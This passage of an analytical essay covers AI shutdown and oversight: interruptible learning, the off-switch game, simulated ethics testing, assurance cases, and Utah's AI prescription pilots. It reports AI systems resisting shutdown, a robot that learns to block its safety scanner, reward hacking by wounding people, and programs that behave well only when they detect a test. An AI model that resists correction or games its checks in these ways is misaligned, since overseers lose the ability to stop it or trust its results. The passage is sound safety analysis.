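| Sarsa | The next action taken, including shutdowns | 0.5 | Stay in and sort (0.6) |
| Repaired Sarsa | The next action under the robot's own policy | 1 | Go outside |
| Evolution strategies | The total reward collected | 0.5 | Stay in and sort (0.6) |

Langlois and Everitt showed that a method can learn about the policy it is following and still ignore interruptions, as the repaired Sarsa does. Researchers had thought that Q-learning ignores interruptions, and the original Sarsa does not, because Q-learning learns about the best policy instead. Langlois and Everitt also point out that ignoring interruptions has a drawback, because a robot that learns as if its commands always took effect will not learn to avoid damaging its own joints.

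Orseau and Armstrong proved that an idealised learner, far beyond what any real computer could run, can be safely interruptible in a weaker sense, on average over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently intelligent machine must resist shutdown. It is a good counterexample, but it doesn't show that the machines people build will be interruptible. They left open whether methods that search directly among policies can easily be made safely interruptible.

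The guarantee for Q-learning also depends on conditions that the arm at the workbench cannot meet. The robot must face a finite number of situations and try every action in each of them infinitely many times, which no factory would allow beside a worker. Even then, the proof only describes what the robot's behaviour approaches in the long run, not what it will do on a given day.

A more awkward condition of the proof is that some presses of the button may fail at first, because a robot that is always interrupted in some situation never finds out what else it could have done there. In one permitted schedule, the probability θ that a press works is 1 − 1/log t after t steps, so about 7 per cent of presses would still fail after a million steps. For an emergency stop, it is much better to make every press work and accept that the robot may never learn the best behaviour in situations where it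 is interrupted.

The guarantee also depends on how engineers record a stop. Suppose the safety controller cuts the power while the program is ordering the arm forwards. The engineers have to record in the training data that the arm received an order to halt. If they record an order to advance followed by no movement, the stop again becomes part of the environment the program learns from, and even Q-learning can learn to avoid the place where it happened.

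### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility aims to make a machine indifferent to being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for conditions under which a machine would gain by leaving its off switch alone. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only probabilities for its possible values. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a perfectly reliable human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting is worth max(U, 0).

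Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the average of either:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the robot's highest expected payoff without the human. Deferring to the human never lowers that payoff, and raises it whenever U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the arm could save time by swinging a part across the bench. The robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to the swing being worth +10 and 0.1 to it being worth −20 because a colleague is leaning over the bench. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to the human has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9, because the human prevents the bad swing.

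If the human makes the wrong choice at a rate e in both cases, deferring is worth

0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e

which is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 0.18. At an error rate of 25 per cent deferring is worth 6.25, so a robot that maximises expected value will act without asking. Sometimes it should. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which ought not to offer the child an off switch.

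The limit on human error becomes stricter as the robot grows more confident.

| Robot's probability that the swing is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01e | 0.2% |

A robot that is certain about what a human wants will defer only if that human never errs, even though the robot may be wrong. Designers can't solve this by making the robot doubt everything, because it would then be too unsure to choose useful actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches its evidence.

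They also studied a human who errs mostly when little is at stake and allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 5, she would wrongly stop the good swing 12 per cent of the time but allow the bad one only 2 per cent of the time, so deferring would be worth about 7.9. Real overseers may be less reliable when much is at stake, as the radiologists in the mammogram experiment were. If the human erred as often as the most experienced radiologists did, deferring would be worth only 6.3, so the robot would stop asking.

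### Why incentives make a weak requirement

Some recent AI models have acted against shutdown in tests, so a regulator has a practical reason to ask whether incentives alone could keep an off switch working. To check a requirement based on such incentives, a tester would need to know the machine's probabilities, the values it assigns to outcomes and its estimate of the human's error rate, which are not explicitly listed in a neural network. A hundred successful stops would show only that the machine deferred given the beliefs it had during those tests.

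An off switch is most useful when the designers have made a mistake, but the same mistake can remove the machine's reason to obey it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one robot in ten has a sign error in its objective. In half of all cases, a faulty robot assigns a value of +54 to an action whose true value is −50, and it takes that action whatever the human orders, including shutdown. This happens 5 per cent of the time and causes an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the rest of the game can earn.

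Programming the robot to obey every shutdown order makes the game worth playing again, but only if the robot can't avoid receiving such orders. Designers might reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is too large, a robot that is working properly will shut down too. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would have gained by continuing, the robot will avoid the button whenever that gives it even a slight advantage. Carey concludes that a shutdown module should be small and simple enough to verify, and should work even if the designers have made serious errors elsewhere.

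Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, questions whether even a machine with the right objective would defer. In his example, an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel whose value to its user could be anything from −10 to 90. If the chance of a misleading answer exceeds about 1.2 per cent, the assistant does better by booking without asking, and people misspeak, lie and deceive themselves more often than that. The assistant may still gain by hearing the answer, but it can then ignore it. Neth adds that machines which give extra weight to the worst outcome, as cautious designers might want, can do better by avoiding information.

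Defenders of the game can reply that a machine with good reason to think its user misspoke is right to go ahead. Neth answers that this is reassuring only if the machine started with sensible beliefs about what people value. The game was meant to help designers who can't write down the right values, and writing down the right beliefs about values is presumably just as hard. His answer seems decisive for a safety requirement, because people need the off switch most when the machine's beliefs are wrong.

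The human may also lack information that the machine has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has obtained code to delete files. Only the user knows her operating system's version, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations of system version and code version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

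| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best policy for both of them therefore sometimes bypasses the user, even though the user is perfectly rational. Telling the user more solves this if the assistant can pass on everything it has observed. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human somewhat more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the best policy defer less often. A regulator could reasonably give up the extra 0.75 for a switch that always works, but would then be imposing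 the stop from outside, regardless of the machine's incentives.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is imperfect, a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is somewhat uncertain about her preferences. This supports one modest design rule, which is that designers should avoid learning methods that give a single confident estimate of what people want.

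### When the button comes too late

Even a machine that always obeys its stop button will stop only if someone notices a problem and presses it. In *The “big red button” is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz object that proposals for safe buttons leave this out. They imagine a car that keeps learning and learns to stop recognising people waiting to cross, because it then arrives sooner. Its passengers would have no reason to stop it until it sped through a crossing. Arnold and Scheutz accept the button as a backup, but want testing to find such changes before the machine acts on them.

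One proposal is to run a separate layer of software, the "ethical core", beneath the machine's main program, where that program can't access it.

1. At an unpredictable moment, the core matches a simulated world to what the machine's sensors are reporting.
2. It copies the main program and connects the copy to the simulation, while the original carries on working.
3. It gives the copy a morally difficult situation for which it already has an acceptable answer.
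4. If the copy responds acceptably, the core discards it. If not, the core stops both programs, and a simple shutdown program brings the machine to a state in which someone can turn it off.

One of their examples is a rescue robot that earns credit for each wounded person it reports, and learns to wound healthy people so it can report them. In the simulation, the copy would attack someone who doesn't exist. The core could similarly test a copy of the care robot with a simulated patient who refuses her blood thinner. The original program can't learn from the test because it receives no information from the copy.

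How soon the tests find a fault depends on how often the scenarios expose it. If a fault appears in 2 per cent of scenarios and the core runs one every hour, the fault has a 62 per cent chance of remaining undetected after a day (0.98²⁴) and a 3 per cent chance after a week. The car could reach a real crossing long before then, so simulated testing can also come too late. Hourly tests will also shut down a healthy care robot about every six weeks if one scenario in a thousand wrongly fails a sound program.

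A program could behave well only in the simulation, much as Volkswagen cars cut their emissions when they detected a test. Arnold and Scheutz want the simulation to be realistic enough to prevent this. They also argue that generating a dilemma with its solution is much easier than solving one, so a machine is unlikely to fake the right answer. But the machine may not have to solve the dilemma to recognize the simulation. It might notice a missing detail, such as a simulated patient who never coughs. Leike and colleagues designed a test for this problem in which a robot is penalized for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, and the robot can tell whether one is. A tester could run the care robot with and without signs of supervision and compare its behavior.

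Arnold and Scheutz admit that passing the tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The scenarios have to resemble the situations the machine will face. Arnold and Scheutz have no method yet for harms that emerge slowly, such as a way of rationing supplies that looks fair each day but leads to a severe shortage. They also leave open who should write the scenarios and whose ethics the answers should reflect. They still prefer verification, and offer the ethical core for programs whose workings nobody can inspect.

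### Keeping the stop outside the learned program

Carey's small module and the shutdown program in the ethical core both work without relying on the learned program. The chain from the workbench arm's scanner to its brakes is already similar, and European law already limits how a learning machine may change its safety settings. A learning machine should therefore be required to have a stop that works whatever the program has learned.

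An engineer can test whether a robot arm's safety stop depends on its learned program by replacing that program with one that orders full speed and ignores every signal. If the arm still halts within the permitted distance when someone steps towards it, the stop doesn't depend on the program. The result remains valid after the program learns something new, as long as the safety system, the load and the arm's maximum speed haven't changed.

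The learned program can still affect whether the stop is triggered. An arm that loses time whenever its scanner detects the worker might learn to put crates where they block the scanner's view. The safety controller would be unchanged, and the test with the substitute program would still succeed. The requirement must therefore also cover learned behavior that affects whether the stop is triggered, and testers must check this behavior again after every update.

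Engineers could train one copy of the program with interruptions and another without, then give each the same 1,000 tasks. If the first copy blocks the scanner in 60 tasks and the second in 58, the interruptions have probably made no difference. If the figures are 200 and 58, the first copy has learned to avoid being stopped. Both copies would need a fix for blocking the scanner in either case, but the engineers would also need to change how the program learns from stops in the second case.

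A machine that learns all day has no obvious moment for a retest. Its maker can create one by keeping the machine's behaviour fixed while it collects data at work. The maker then trains a new version elsewhere and installs it only after it passes the test. The arm would adapt to a new worker more slowly, perhaps once a week instead of every minute.

For the care robot, the independent part could be a separate timer that alerts the nurse if the pillbox stays shut for an hour after a dose is due. The timer should read the lid sensor directly, because a faulty learned program could keep reporting that nothing is wrong.

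## How much evidence is enough to delegate

Suppose a tester leaves the care robot's pillbox shut for each of a hundred scheduled doses, and the separate timer alerts the nurse every time. The timer is probably fairly reliable, but before a clinic depends on it, a regulator needs to know which failure rates those hundred successes rule out.

### The rule of three

The estimate of 340 years of trials for one robot arm came from the formula for the chance of a clean record, e^(−λn), where λ is the hourly failure rate and n the number of hours. A tester can also use the formula to find the highest rate that n clean hours leave plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

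e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works for separate trials, so a hundred trials without a failure show only that the timer fails less than about 3 times in 100.

For a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours, the rule again requires 3 million hours without a failure. Any failure during the trial increases the number of hours required.

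| Failures seen | Hours needed to show a rate below one per million | Years on one arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 340 |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 540 |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 720 |

A regulator who requires a trial with no failures will also reject many good machines. An arm with half the permitted failure rate has a 22 per cent chance of running for 3 million hours without a failure (e^(−1.5)). One with a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance. The tester must also fix the length of the trial beforehand, because a maker who starts the trial again after every failure can eventually report a long run without failures from a bad machine.

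### Miles without a driver

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. Crashes in the United States were killing 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles that the cars would have to drive without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance, and the result would show only that they were no worse than human drivers. To show that they were 20 per cent better, with an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the same fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving alone before the cars went on sale.

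Companies have since collected many of the miles by carrying passengers. Waymo reported 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025, more than twice the distance covered by the figures that the British transport department considered. It also reported about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had in the same places. This is strong evidence because serious injuries are common enough for a difference to show over that distance.

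The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Over 127 million miles, human drivers at the national rate would have about 1.4 fatal outcomes on average, with about a one-in-four chance of having none. Analysts also disagree about which deaths to count. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a person. The national rate includes every death, whoever caused it. Counting this death on the same basis raises the required distance from 275 million to about 435 million miles, although the Waymo could hardly have prevented it.

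The fleet will pass these totals if it keeps growing, but its miles are spread across successive versions of the software. If Waymo updates that software every few weeks, the latest version has driven fewer than 275 million miles. Most of the fleet's miles were also on city streets, while the national death rate includes deaths on fast rural roads.

### How engineers avoid the wait

Engineers have certified stop functions for decades without waiting 340 years, because they can calculate the failure rate of the whole from tests of its parts. A relay, for instance, wears out mainly by switching, and a laboratory can switch a batch of relays once a second and reach 2 million operations in 23 days. If a tenth of the relays have failed dangerously by then, engineers using ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls, estimate the average life at ten times as many operations, or 20 million.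 A relay in the arm that switches 20 times an hour would take a million hours to reach 20 million operations, so its rate is about one dangerous failure per million hours.

The engineer then adds a self-test and a second relay.

| Design | Calculation | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| One relay | From the wear test | 1 |
| One relay with a self-test that finds 90% of failures in time | 1 × 0.1 | 0.1 |
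| Two such relays, with 5% of failures disabling both | 0.1 × 0.05 | 0.005 |

Two separate failures could also coincide, but with yearly inspections this adds only about 0.0001. It would take about 68,000 years to show a rate of 0.005 by observing one arm.

Each figure in the table can be challenged. Engineers check the 90 per cent by fault injection, deliberately causing faults to see what the system does. They might hold a contact shut, short-circuit a cable or corrupt a number in the controller's memory. If the self-test finds 180 of 200 such faults, the figure is reasonable, provided the faults resemble those that occur in service. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the same technique applied to a robot arm designed to catch debris in orbit. Software monitors detected the injected faults, and trials on real hardware exposed limitations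 that the simulations had missed.

These calculations cover wear and damage, but software doesn't wear out. A programming mistake is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety electronics, therefore requires stricter specification, review and testing of code as the stakes rise, rather than a measured failure rate.

### Why learned perception is different

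Suppose the integrator replaces the workbench's laser scanner with a camera and a neural network that recognises people. The network fails on particular images, such as a worker in a dark coat in front of a dark machine. How often it fails depends on what people wear and where they stand, so the rate can differ between factories, and a catalogue cannot list one laboratory measurement that applies to all of them.

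Adding a second network helps less than adding a second relay. If two networks each miss one person in 1,000 and the misses are independent, both will miss the same person one time in a million. But networks trained on similar pictures tend to miss people in the same pictures. If the second misses a tenth of the people the first missed, the pair will miss one person in 10,000. John Knight and Nancy Leveson found this problem in ordinary software in 1986. They had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A camera and a pressure-sensitive mat make a better pair, because a dark coat that makes the camera miss someone doesn't stop the mat from detecting their weight.

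Self-tests are also weaker for neural networks than for conventional controllers. A controller can detect a welded relay by comparing the contact's position with the command it sent. A network that reports an empty floor has nothing to compare the report with, and it may be highly confident when it is wrong. Testers can inject faults by blurring the picture or covering part of the lens, but only faults they have thought of. For moral judgements, such as when to repeat a reminder, they often have no correct answer to test against either.

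The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on AI in safety functions. It asks how directly the AI affects safety, from making the safety decision itself to being so well separated that it has no influence. It also sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I, which engineers can assess with existing safety standards;
- Class II, which existing standards don't fully cover, but for which engineers can identify other methods that make up the difference;
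- Class III, for which no known set of methods is enough.

One of the designs it discusses puts the AI under a conventional supervisor that limits what the AI can do. At the workbench, the network could slow the arm early when it recognised someone approaching, which would avoid needless stops. The scanner and safety controller would still guarantee the stop, so the factory would depend on the network only for productivity. This is the best option where it is available, but the care robot has no equivalent of the scanner to limit its judgement about a refused tablet.

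The report contains guidance but no requirements, and the two standards bodies have been developing a more detailed specification, TS 22440. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and calls for makers to argue that the system is safe, including evidence about its training data. Farrell and colleagues still describe the assurance of autonomous systems as unresolved.

### Assurance cases

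Engineers who write an assurance case start with the claim that a system is acceptable for a stated use, and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one. The claim that the arm is safe beside a trained worker might depend on claims that the scanner detects her, the controller signals a stop and the brakes hold. Stopping tests would support the claim about the brakes. Britain required such cases from offshore oil operators after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988.

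Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with boxes for claims, assumptions and evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe its use for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables with poor sonar data and no satellite positioning. They also describe a safety case for a drone that inspects mines. The drone has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal, so the case combined an analysis of hazards such as collision and explosion with simulations and laboratory flights.

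An assurance case can combine different kinds of evidence, so no one kind has to support the whole case. A calculated failure rate for the relay, a software check of the care robot's rules and a clinical trial like IDx-DR's can each support one claim.

Zoe Porter and colleagues extended the method to ethics in 2023. They proposed a reusable pattern for arguing that a system is ethically acceptable in a particular setting, and illustrated it with an imaginary robot taxi service. The pattern includes claims about benefit, harm and human autonomy. These are combined in a claim about justice, which is that the benefits, the remaining risks and any loss of autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. Transparency supports all of these claims, because people outside the company must be able to examine the argument. The table applies the pattern to the care robot.

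| Claim | Evidence it would need | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit: patients miss fewer doses they need | A comparison of wards with and without the robot over several months | The sensor counts opened lids, not swallowed tablets |
| Harm: the remaining risk of a wrong or repeated dose is tolerable | A hazard analysis, planted errors and incident records | Too few patients to reveal a rare overdose |
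| Autonomy: patients can refuse a reminder or the robot itself | Staged refusals, consent records and interviews | Patients may agree because they depend on the clinic |
| Fairness: no group bears the risks while others get the benefits | Results for each group, such as patients with poor hearing, and for the nurses | Small groups supply little data |

Even with all this evidence, someone would have to decide, for example, whether preventing ten missed doses a month made it acceptable for two patients to feel watched. The pattern requires the clinic to state its decision where patients and regulators can dispute it.

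### When a good argument has weak evidence

A clear diagram can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. They missed the fire hazard and left about 40 per cent of the hazards on their list unresolved. Leveson argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage such mistakes, because people who are asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is.

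A diagram also doesn't show how doubt accumulates over a long argument. If a case depends on ten claims, each independently 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60 per cent.

Defenders reply that without a safety case, the same weak evidence would be scattered through hundreds of documents and be even harder to find. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer, and call them "risk cases". Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby would require authors to record reasons why each claim might be false, and to answer them. The defenders' reply succeeds only if somebody competent has the time and motive to attack the safety case. A regulator could pay a separate team to write the case against approval, and read both.

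### Justifying an agent before building it

In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) propose that developers justify an AI agent before they choose its design, because a team that has spent two years on a machine will be reluctant to conclude that it should not exist. The justification goes in a document they call an Agency Justification Record, which has six criteria. A task that meets most of them is a strong candidate for an agent. They compare an agent that coordinates a hospital patient's discharge with one that comments on programmers' code.

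| Criterion | Hospital discharge | Code review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fix the steps in advance | Met: many exceptions across several systems | Not met: the checks are mostly known |
| The information is unstructured or ambiguous | Met: clinical notes and insurers' letters | Not met: explicit rules |
| The task requires action in several systems | Met: patient records, insurance and booking | Not met: it only reads code |
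| People can check progress along the way | Met | Met |
| People can limit the harm | Met: a clinician must sign off | Met: a developer checks each comment |
| The agent beats the simpler method by a margin set beforehand | Met on paper: at least 20% less delay and medication error over 90 patient episodes | Not met: little expected gain |

The code reviewer fails four criteria, so the team would use an ordinary prompted language model instead. An agent is disqualified, however many criteria it meets, when a fixed workflow already does the job adequately, when nobody can verify the outcome, when the actions are irreversible or high-stakes, or when the designers want several agents only because the arrangement looks neat.

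The hospital can still use its agent under the ban on high-stakes actions, even though a mistaken discharge can kill someone, because a second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sorts the agent's possible actions into three tiers of authority. The agent may read the patient's chart and compare lists of medicines by itself. It may draft discharge instructions, but a clinician must approve them. It may never sign a discharge order, send instructions to the patient or change a standing prescription. The hospital has therefore delegated the preparation but kept the consequential decision. Patient safety then depends on how carefully the clinician reads the drafts, so the hospital would have to test the clinician as well as the agent.

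The policy also specifies when the agent must give up, for example if chart data are still missing after two hours. A new version of the underlying model must pass tests of both its accuracy and the limits on its authority, and a clinician must approve the change. Arora and colleagues cite an index of 30 deployed agents, 25 of which had disclosed no internal safety evaluation.

Fixing the 20 per cent threshold in advance is the most valuable part of the proposal, because it prevents a team from finding some measure on which the agent did well and declaring success. But 90 episodes are too few to judge medication errors. If 10 per cent of discharges currently involve an error, 90 episodes would normally include 9, and a reduction of at least 20 per cent would mean 7 or fewer. An agent that made no difference would meet that target by chance 31 per cent of the time, while one that really cut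 errors by a fifth would meet it only 57 per cent of the time. Delay is easier to measure. If it averages 10 hours, with a standard deviation of about 10 hours, an agent that made no difference would appear to cut it by a fifth only about 3 per cent of the time. The hospital could use the 90 episodes to judge delay and collect several thousand before drawing conclusions about errors.

Arora and colleagues developed the two documents with advice from two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested them on a real project. They present the hospital agent as an illustration.

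### More confidence for graver actions

Three tiers are a coarse way to divide up authority, since the care robot might be sure enough to repeat a reminder without being sure enough to cancel one. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", a region of actions that an institution authorises in advance. An action must satisfy four conditions: the agent has understood the task, it is using permitted evidence, it is following a permitted method, and it has the authority to act. An action a lies inside the envelope if

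Pr(all four conditions hold for a) ≥ α(R(a))

where R(a) is the severity of the action and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. Their main example is an assistant that rebooks a business trip. It may hold a new fare by itself if the flight is domestic, in the same cabin and at most 200 more expensive. It may not buy the ticket, and it must ask about anything international.

Armesto and Kolb leave the thresholds to the institution. One way to set them is to compare gains with losses. If acting correctly gains G compared with asking a person, and acting wrongly loses L, acting is worthwhile on average when the probability p of being right satisfies

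pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(L + G)

Suppose each correct action by the care robot saves a nurse one unit of time. If an unnecessary reminder causes 1 unit of annoyance, the robot needs to be more than 50 per cent sure before sending one. If wrongly telling the patient's daughter about a missed dose could do 19 units of damage to trust, it needs to be more than 95 per cent sure. If wrongly cancelling a reminder for a blood thinner could do 999 units of harm, it needs to be more than 99.9 per cent sure.

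The robot's reported confidence also has to be accurate. Suppose it reports being 99.9 per cent sure. By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3,000 such cases without an error to show, at the 95 per cent confidence level, that it is right at least that often. The most serious actions require the highest accuracy and therefore the most evidence, but they are often the rarest. A clinic that sees thirty such cases a year would need a century to collect 3,000, so it should leave them to a nurse.

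Actions that are acceptable separately can also be wrong together. Armesto and Kolb give the example of a person who may draft and approve payments, but must not do both for the same payment. A tester therefore has to try sequences of actions as well as single actions. The scheme is still conceptual, with no results from a deployed system.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has let several companies earn wider authority on the basis of reviewed cases. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend particular state rules if the agency that enforces them agrees. One company, Doctronic, has an AI system that renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

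The plan has three phases, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews each one soon afterwards. In the third, doctors check a random sample. The state has set similar stages for Legion Health, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy), and for Nolla Health, whose system writes new prescriptions for acne creams and gels (HealthDay, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*, 2026).

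| Company | Doctor reviews before sending | Doctor reviews after sending | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legion | First 250 requests, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Random monthly sample |
| Nolla | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% a month |

Legion can pass the first stage with 4 disagreements in 250, but its true rate of disagreement could still be as high as about 3.6 per cent. If it also passed the second stage with 9 disagreements in 1,000, that upper limit would fall to about 1.6 per cent. These are sensible tests for common mistakes, but they provide little evidence about rare, serious ones. If one renewal in 2,000 would do grave harm, the reviewers would have about a 54 per cent chance of finding no such case among the 1,250 reviewed across both stages.

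Doctronic's original gate of 250 renewals in total was weaker because its system covers 191 drugs, so the average would have been little more than one renewal per drug. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals separately, and the office must still approve the move to the second phase. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide. Much like the delegation envelope, the office requires more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

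### What the doctors' agreement measures

After seven months Doctronic was still in the first phase, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported. In the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and passed the rest to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others. A second doctor then reviewed those others, which brought the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate to 97 per cent. That figure is generous, because a second doctor might also have objected to some of the renewals the first had approved. The sample was also small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent evaluation.

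According to slides in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system as often as they agreed with one another. This is encouraging for Doctronic, but it makes agreement harder to use as a threshold. If doctors reviewing Legion's cases agreed with each other only 91 per cent of the time, even an excellent system would be unlikely to reach 98 per cent agreement with them, just as no program could have agreed with the Andersons' ethicists more than 88 per cent of the time.

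In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the programme's immediate suspension. It complained that nobody had consulted it and that patients who renew without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The state refused because doctors were still reviewing every renewal. That answers the objection only for the first phase, and the concern about missing assessments applies most strongly to later phases. The American College of Physicians said that agreement rates alone do not establish that the system is safe for independent use. The college is right, because the reviewers judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the system never asked about dizziness, a doctor reading its notes could make the same mistake. To find such errors, the state would have to follow patients afterwards, or have doctors interview some of them without seeing the AI's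 notes.

About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no reports of serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible vulnerabilities.

### Removing the reviewer

Utah does avoid one serious mistake by recording what the AI recommended before a doctor corrected it. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls the mistake "masking". If a system is right in a share r of cases and reviewers correct a share c of its errors, the share of correct final decisions is

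r + (1 − r)c

If a system is right 90 per cent of the time and reviewers catch 70 per cent of its errors, 97 per cent of the final decisions are correct. A regulator who saw only the 97 per cent might remove the reviewers, and accuracy would fall to 90 per cent. Azevedo therefore argues that a system's authority should depend on its results before correction. His evidence comes from theory and simulations, but the arithmetic applies to any reviewed system.

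Reviewing a small sample corrects few errors. By the same formula, if doctors reviewed only a tenth of those cases before the decisions took effect, 90.7 per cent of decisions would be correct. In Utah's last stage, doctors see the sample after the prescriptions have gone out, so the review is mainly useful for detecting deterioration, and it may do that slowly. If a company issued 500 prescriptions in a month and its error rate had risen to 3 per cent, a doctor who checked 50 of them would have a 22 per cent chance of finding no errors, even if she recognised every error in the sample.

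Companies also have reasons to change a system that has passed. Doctors judged 31 per cent of Doctronic's referrals overly cautious, and one of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might well help patients, but the reviewed cases would then come from an earlier version. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns that vendors may make significant changes after approval without facing the same scrutiny. The state could require any change to the referral rules to go back to the first phase, with a doctor reviewing the next 250 renewals in each affected group before they reach a pharmacy.
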